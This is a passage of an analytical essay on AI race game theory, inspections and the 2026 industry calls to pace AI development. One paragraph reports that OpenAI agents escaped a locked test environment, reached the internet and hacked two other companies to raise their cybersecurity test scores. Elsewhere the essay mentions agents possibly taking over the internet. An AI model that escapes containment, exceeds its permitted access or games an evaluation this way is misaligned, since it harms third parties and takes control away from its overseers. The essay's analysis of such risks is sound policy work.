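The dates come from payoffs chosen for illustration. They also depend on the assumption that a leader loses its position as soon as a rival passes its frozen models. If the winner were whoever reached the final level of AI first, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would overtake the leader but still lose, because the leader would restart on schedule and pull ahead again.

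In a version of the model with much higher risks (an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% under the pause), detecting cheating does not deter it at first. A leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to increase the danger by racing. The follower knows this, so it does not fear punishment. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to race to be believable. Cooperation is then possible for only about four months before growth in computing power ends it.

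### When information makes a race worse

Inspectors gather information, which some argue makes races more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is its probability of avoiding a disaster.

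Take two teams with abilities between 0 and 2, each of which thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. The risk of disaster depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own ability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning, and at these values cutting corners gains it too little to justify the danger. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When both abilities are public, the leader knows the size of its lead. If the lead is 0.3, it lowers its care to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

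*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model by adding luck, so that the stronger competitor does not always win. When abilities are made public, countries take more risks if they turn out to be closely matched and fewer if they turn out to be far apart. Overall, making abilities public is more dangerous than each country knowing only its own ability only when small leads are very likely to decide the result. In the case the paper plots, this happens when giving up a tenth of its care would raise a country's chance against an equal rival from 50% to about 65% or more. Below that point, public information is safer. Knowing nobody's ability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but real governments know something about their own programmes.

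History has examples of both effects. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed American leaders that they were close behind the Soviet Union, and started the space race. But in the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own, and learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

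In both models, the competitors are already racing and learn about each other's capability. An inspector who reports on compliance instead tells a government whether its rival is racing at all, which is what the government needs to know in an assurance game. Neither model gives any reason to think this information would increase the danger. While both sides keep a pause, a leader that learns its rival is close behind isn't racing, so it can't cut corners to stay ahead.

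Inspectors cannot always separate the two kinds of information. A count of a country's chips shows whether it has kept to a limit, but also how fast it could move if it broke the agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides would start racing with a good idea of how close the race was, which is the most dangerous case in the table above. This is a reason to design inspections that give a yes-or-no result and reveal little else, as inspections of covered warheads did under START. Hiding everything would be worse, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements.

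### Inspectors as spies

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose argument Katzke and Futerman adopt, think arms control is rare because states fear what inspectors will see. An inspection has to show enough to ease the other side's suspicion, but if it shows too much it can expose the inspected state's weak points, and that state may prefer to pay for an arms race.

For AI, the secrets include algorithms and trained models, which a spy could copy. Leaks would also undermine verification, because they would help the follower catch up sooner. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the rate at which techniques spread from the leader to the follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Inspectors who took techniques home would shorten that time. The paper counts only the resources used for monitoring, not this effect, so the agreement in its example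 might end sooner than calculated.

Some precautions are simple. Katzke and Futerman suggest that countries keep the chips that run military AI away from the data centres that inspectors will visit. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre where machines would do some of the checking, so that fewer people would see anything secret.

Each side would still worry that the other had hidden a back door in the checking equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make a security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor to report accurately. But each bloc could lock the other's chips by designing its processor to produce a different output at a chosen moment.

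Katzke and Futerman expect states to accept some loss of secrecy because they would gain so much from avoiding a race. In RAND's example, a country that rates the danger at 30 gains 30 from an agreement, and one that rates it at 10 gains 10. Each would refuse inspections if the harm from lost secrets exceeded that gain. A country that doubts the danger will therefore tolerate the least inspection, even though it is the one with a reason to cheat.

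## What happened when AI companies called for slowing down together in 2026?

In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies said their industry should slow down. Almost everything they proposed depended on a rival company, the American government or China acting too. They offered mainly to let inspectors in regardless of what others did.

### From June to September

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made the first call on 4 June, when it said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and that its research institute would help build a credible way to do so. *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company gave no details. The day before, OpenAI had argued in a report that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

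Claude already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and the company warned that AI models might soon build their successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI thus stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals, though only after an accident.

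Later that month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that Anthropic endorsed the text.

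The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement did not commit any of them to slowing down. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. That could matter a lot in an assurance game, because a company that would rather not race may do so only because it doubts its rivals know this. But the signatories made it common knowledge only that they wanted the option of slowing down, and it was still unclear whether their companies would ever use it.

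On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios reported all of this in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

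If Hubinger's 10% is also the risk of building at full speed, the earlier build-or-not calculation gives a rough threshold. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer nobody building over building alone. Most people would probably say extinction is far worse than that. A company's shareholders might disagree, since they can lose only what they have invested.

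### What they promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it. He also thought that in six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

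He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it might otherwise be illegal.
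3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing. On the evaluators, he wrote "we will do the same" in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei that day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of these companies with chips, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

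| Who | Promised outright | Made conditional, and on whom |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | To study a way to pause and help build it | A pause, on other leading companies |
| Employees, July | Nothing | Pacing, on an international effort with US support |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Limits on speed, on other companies and democratic governments; global limits, on China |
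| Altman, September | Evaluators inside OpenAI | Agreed on pacing but set no terms |

The unconditional promises concern checking. An evaluator inside Anthropic can report publicly whether the company is keeping to a limit on how fast it develops AI, but in September there was no such limit. Starting with evaluators is sensible, since Amodei thinks they would make later commitments verifiable. But it also meant that both companies could keep their promises in full without slowing down at all.

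Even the slowdown Amodei wanted was modest. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that it is safe, not halting training or technical progress. This is close to RAND's model, in which countries that restrain themselves still build AGI but put more effort into reducing the risk.

### One race inside another

The companies are racing each other, and the United States is racing China. An American company can say it would slow down if its American rivals did. Congress could take away that reason for not slowing down by passing a law that binds them all. But the law would slow the whole country, so members of Congress would have to ask what China would do.

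Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." These are the two premises of "a rival will build it". Like the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1949, Bessent left out the case in which neither side proceeds.

Suppose a company has the payoffs in RAND's example with a danger of 30, so it will slow down only if it is at least about 53% sure that everyone else will. It is 80% sure that its American rivals would slow down and 60% sure that China would. If the two decisions are independent, it is only 48% sure that everyone would, so it races. A law that bound all the American companies, but had no force in China, would raise its confidence to 60%, enough for it to slow down too.

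The companies are partly responsible for the second race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms promoted the idea of a contest with China while companies such as Palantir and Scale won defence contracts. A profitable argument can still be true, but companies that told Washington for years that America must win are badly placed to persuade it that America should now go more slowly.

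### Slowing down by the size of the lead

Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He thought Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if those risks didn't lead to disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. But unlike Bessent, he concluded that democracies could slow down, as long as they slowed by no more than their lead over China.

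If America is six months ahead and China keeps going at the same speed, American companies can work at half speed for a year before China catches up. With a three-month lead, they can do so for six months.

Amodei also wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The American lead over China may be too short to allow that delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with freely downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American ones. The true lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic has argued for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough for the delay Amodei wants.

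A lead might also last longer than the simple calculation suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower slows down once the leader stops, because it has less to copy. If this is true of China, part of China's speed depends on America's. *America First*, an essay on the employees' statement, asks whether the United States could pace AI by itself, and notes that the case for global coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake. The essay's opening claim, that only one country can produce a frontier model, is harder to accept, because Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance by the beginning of August.

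Whatever the exact numbers, Bessent's premise does not support his conclusion. Even if China never pauses, a country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. The leading company in Fudenberg and Koh's example does this and loses little by it, and Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a lead so that it could do the same. The danger is that the country uses up its whole lead and ends up in a close race with the safety problem unsolved.

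In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, a writer on AI and education, doubts that anyone can measure the lead, because one country may have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. This is a fair criticism of a rule that companies should slow down by the size of the lead, since they would have to agree on what to measure. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, when discussing China, that AI might escape its makers' control. This is less fair, because Amodei counted the safety risks of Chinese projects as part of the danger.

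The plan must look different to Beijing, because the United States would slow down only as long as it stayed ahead, and Amodei wants it to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime. These conditions partly support the view of the experts in the Global Times who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Bauschard adds that Chinese leaders might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that their time to act was running out, and cites a 2025 report that warned they might then move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort.

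None of this shows whether China is racing because America is. A government that feared American AI would want a model as good as Kimi K3, and so would one that wanted to dominate the world. The experts' complaint is some evidence that they dislike being second, but a country that didn't want to race might object to the same terms.

### "Stop, then"

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Critics of the employees' statement had said much the same in July. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) included the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

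The companies answer that if one of them stopped while the others kept going at full speed, the public would be in roughly the same danger and the company that stopped would have less influence over what happened next. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wrote that the world was locked in a deadly race and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

That answers a demand to stop, but not a demand to slow down a little. Amodei's rule for countries ought to apply to companies too. If Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, it could slow down by the size of its lead without falling behind. Karpf says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Amodei says in his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the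 sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is only partly convinced. He says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

Karpf mainly objects to Anthropic's motive. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A company in first place has an obvious interest in everybody slowing down together, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require the developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". Churchill's naval holiday appealed to Britain for the same reason, since Britain had the larger fleet.

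Altman's and Musk's support is harder to explain this way. If Anthropic was ahead, a general slowdown would have tended to keep their companies behind it. They may have been sincerely worried, or they may have agreed because they did not expect the slowdown to happen, in which case they gave up nothing by agreeing.

Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, so a pact among AI companies to improve their products more slowly might look much like a cartel from outside. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They may be right to oppose a private arrangement among the companies, but their objection has much less force against a speed limit that the government sets and enforces, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

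Many of the people who could set such a limit did not want one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had ruled out stopping while China continued, so the title is an exaggeration. But his plan would still have let China get closer, and a government that values every month of its lead has a reason to object to it.

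Besides fear of China, the American government had a financial reason to keep going. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a president who slowed the companies down would risk a crash even if China stopped too.

### What they did next

On 29 September the heads of the leading companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

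The accord included the evaluators from Amodei's first step but not the limits on speed from his second. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which suggests that he thought the matter was closed. At least Nvidia signed the accord, even though its chief executive had opposed slowing down, but getting everyone to sign is easier when the text requires so little.

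The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. While Altman was still speaking, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may be weaker evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety than it looks. A company that cared only about growth would presumably want the money, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may not have cost it much. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale and warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

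By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised. Amodei had compared them in September to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that the comparison fails because banks listen to supervisors when the government can punish them severely, and the evaluators have no such power behind them. The evaluators can still report what they see, if the company lets them. In an assurance game, a rival deciding whether to slow down needs that information more than it needs penalties, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would need both.

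Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had far more powerful unreleased models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Holding back a finished model is cautious, but it does little to slow the race if the company uses that model to build the next one.

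### From a voluntary plan to a law

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" (AI improving itself without people involved), and pacing of the frontier. The last two would restrain speed directly. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

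He also wrote in the essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI would bring great benefits, and he believed it could be built safely. In June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want that option without wanting to use it now, but the emphasis had changed.

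Of the three reasons, only the one about authoritarian states would disappear if every rival stopped. The other two would remain, so Anthropic would keep building AI without competitors, though presumably more slowly. Amodei added that if the company stopped believing AI could be built safely, it would stop building it. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the danger, not on what rivals do. Hubinger, who helps to form that judgement, had already said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

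Companies' lobbying may be better evidence of what they want than their leaders' writing. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to do the opposite of what the companies say. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI's chief executive promised soon afterward to let outside evaluators in. The company may have opposed the state proposals because it preferred one national rule to many local ones, or because it preferred audits it could end when it liked.

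Anthropic's record had a similar gap. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' existing liability for the harm they cause.

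### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments did discuss AI. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account of the talks included a statement that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

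None of these points limits how fast either country develops AI. A hotline would help if an AI system escaped and the two governments needed to convince each other that it was not an attack. It would be useful in any of the games described earlier, including one in which both sides meant to race to the end. So the talks are evidence that both governments fear accidents, but not that either would accept a slower pace.

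Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause would be more convincing if the United States had proposed a mutual pause and China had refused it. The published results of the talks include no such proposal. As with Truman and Stalin, the belief about what the rival would do may be correct, but nobody has tested it in public.

### Sincere restraint or a wish to race?

Axios called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but anyone who slowed down alone risked defeat. Both are also true in an assurance game. The two games differ in what a company would do if its rivals actually slowed down. The statements fit the assurance game better, because Amodei, Altman and the employees all said they would rather go slowly together than go fast.

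But people who meant to race would have said the same thing, which is Aumann's objection again. The November releases don't show whether the companies were sincere either, because a sincere company that had promised to slow down only if others did would have kept releasing models while its rivals did.

The government's position looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and a president who values dominance for its own sake would race even if China stopped. If so, the race would continue even if all the companies were sincere, because one party that will race whatever the others do is enough to keep it going. The government also doesn't have a single set of preferences. Parekh writes that the same administration took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted access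 to OpenAI's.

A company's response to a proposed binding law would help show whether its call to slow down is sincere. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals should welcome the law because it would restrain them too, while a company that wants to race should prefer voluntary accords. Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI or Anthropic is equally likely to be either kind, and that a sincere company would back a strict, enforceable speed limit 80% of the time and a racer 20% of the time. The observer should then be 80% sure that the company is sincere if it backs the limit, and 20% sure if it lobbies against it.

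It is hard to judge from a company's actual lobbying whether it sincerely wants to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement but warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse, so a sincere company might oppose a particular bill. A leading company might also back a rule because it would hurt smaller competitors more. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be support for a rule that substantially disadvantaged the company supporting it, such as a cap on computing power that applied to the leader first.

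Companies could also state how much they would slow down and which rivals' agreement would be enough, which none of the four promises in the table does. Either company could publish such a conditional commitment now. Signing one would prove little, since a company that preferred to race might sign too. Refusing would be stronger evidence of what a company prefers, because one that preferred mutual restraint would have hardly any reason to refuse.

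OpenAI paused training in July in response to the Hugging Face incident, which created a small natural test of whether Anthropic's restraint was really conditional. A rival who wanted to know would look at what Anthropic did with its own training runs during the weeks when OpenAI's had stopped. Amodei later wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, but the step he committed Anthropic to was admitting evaluators.
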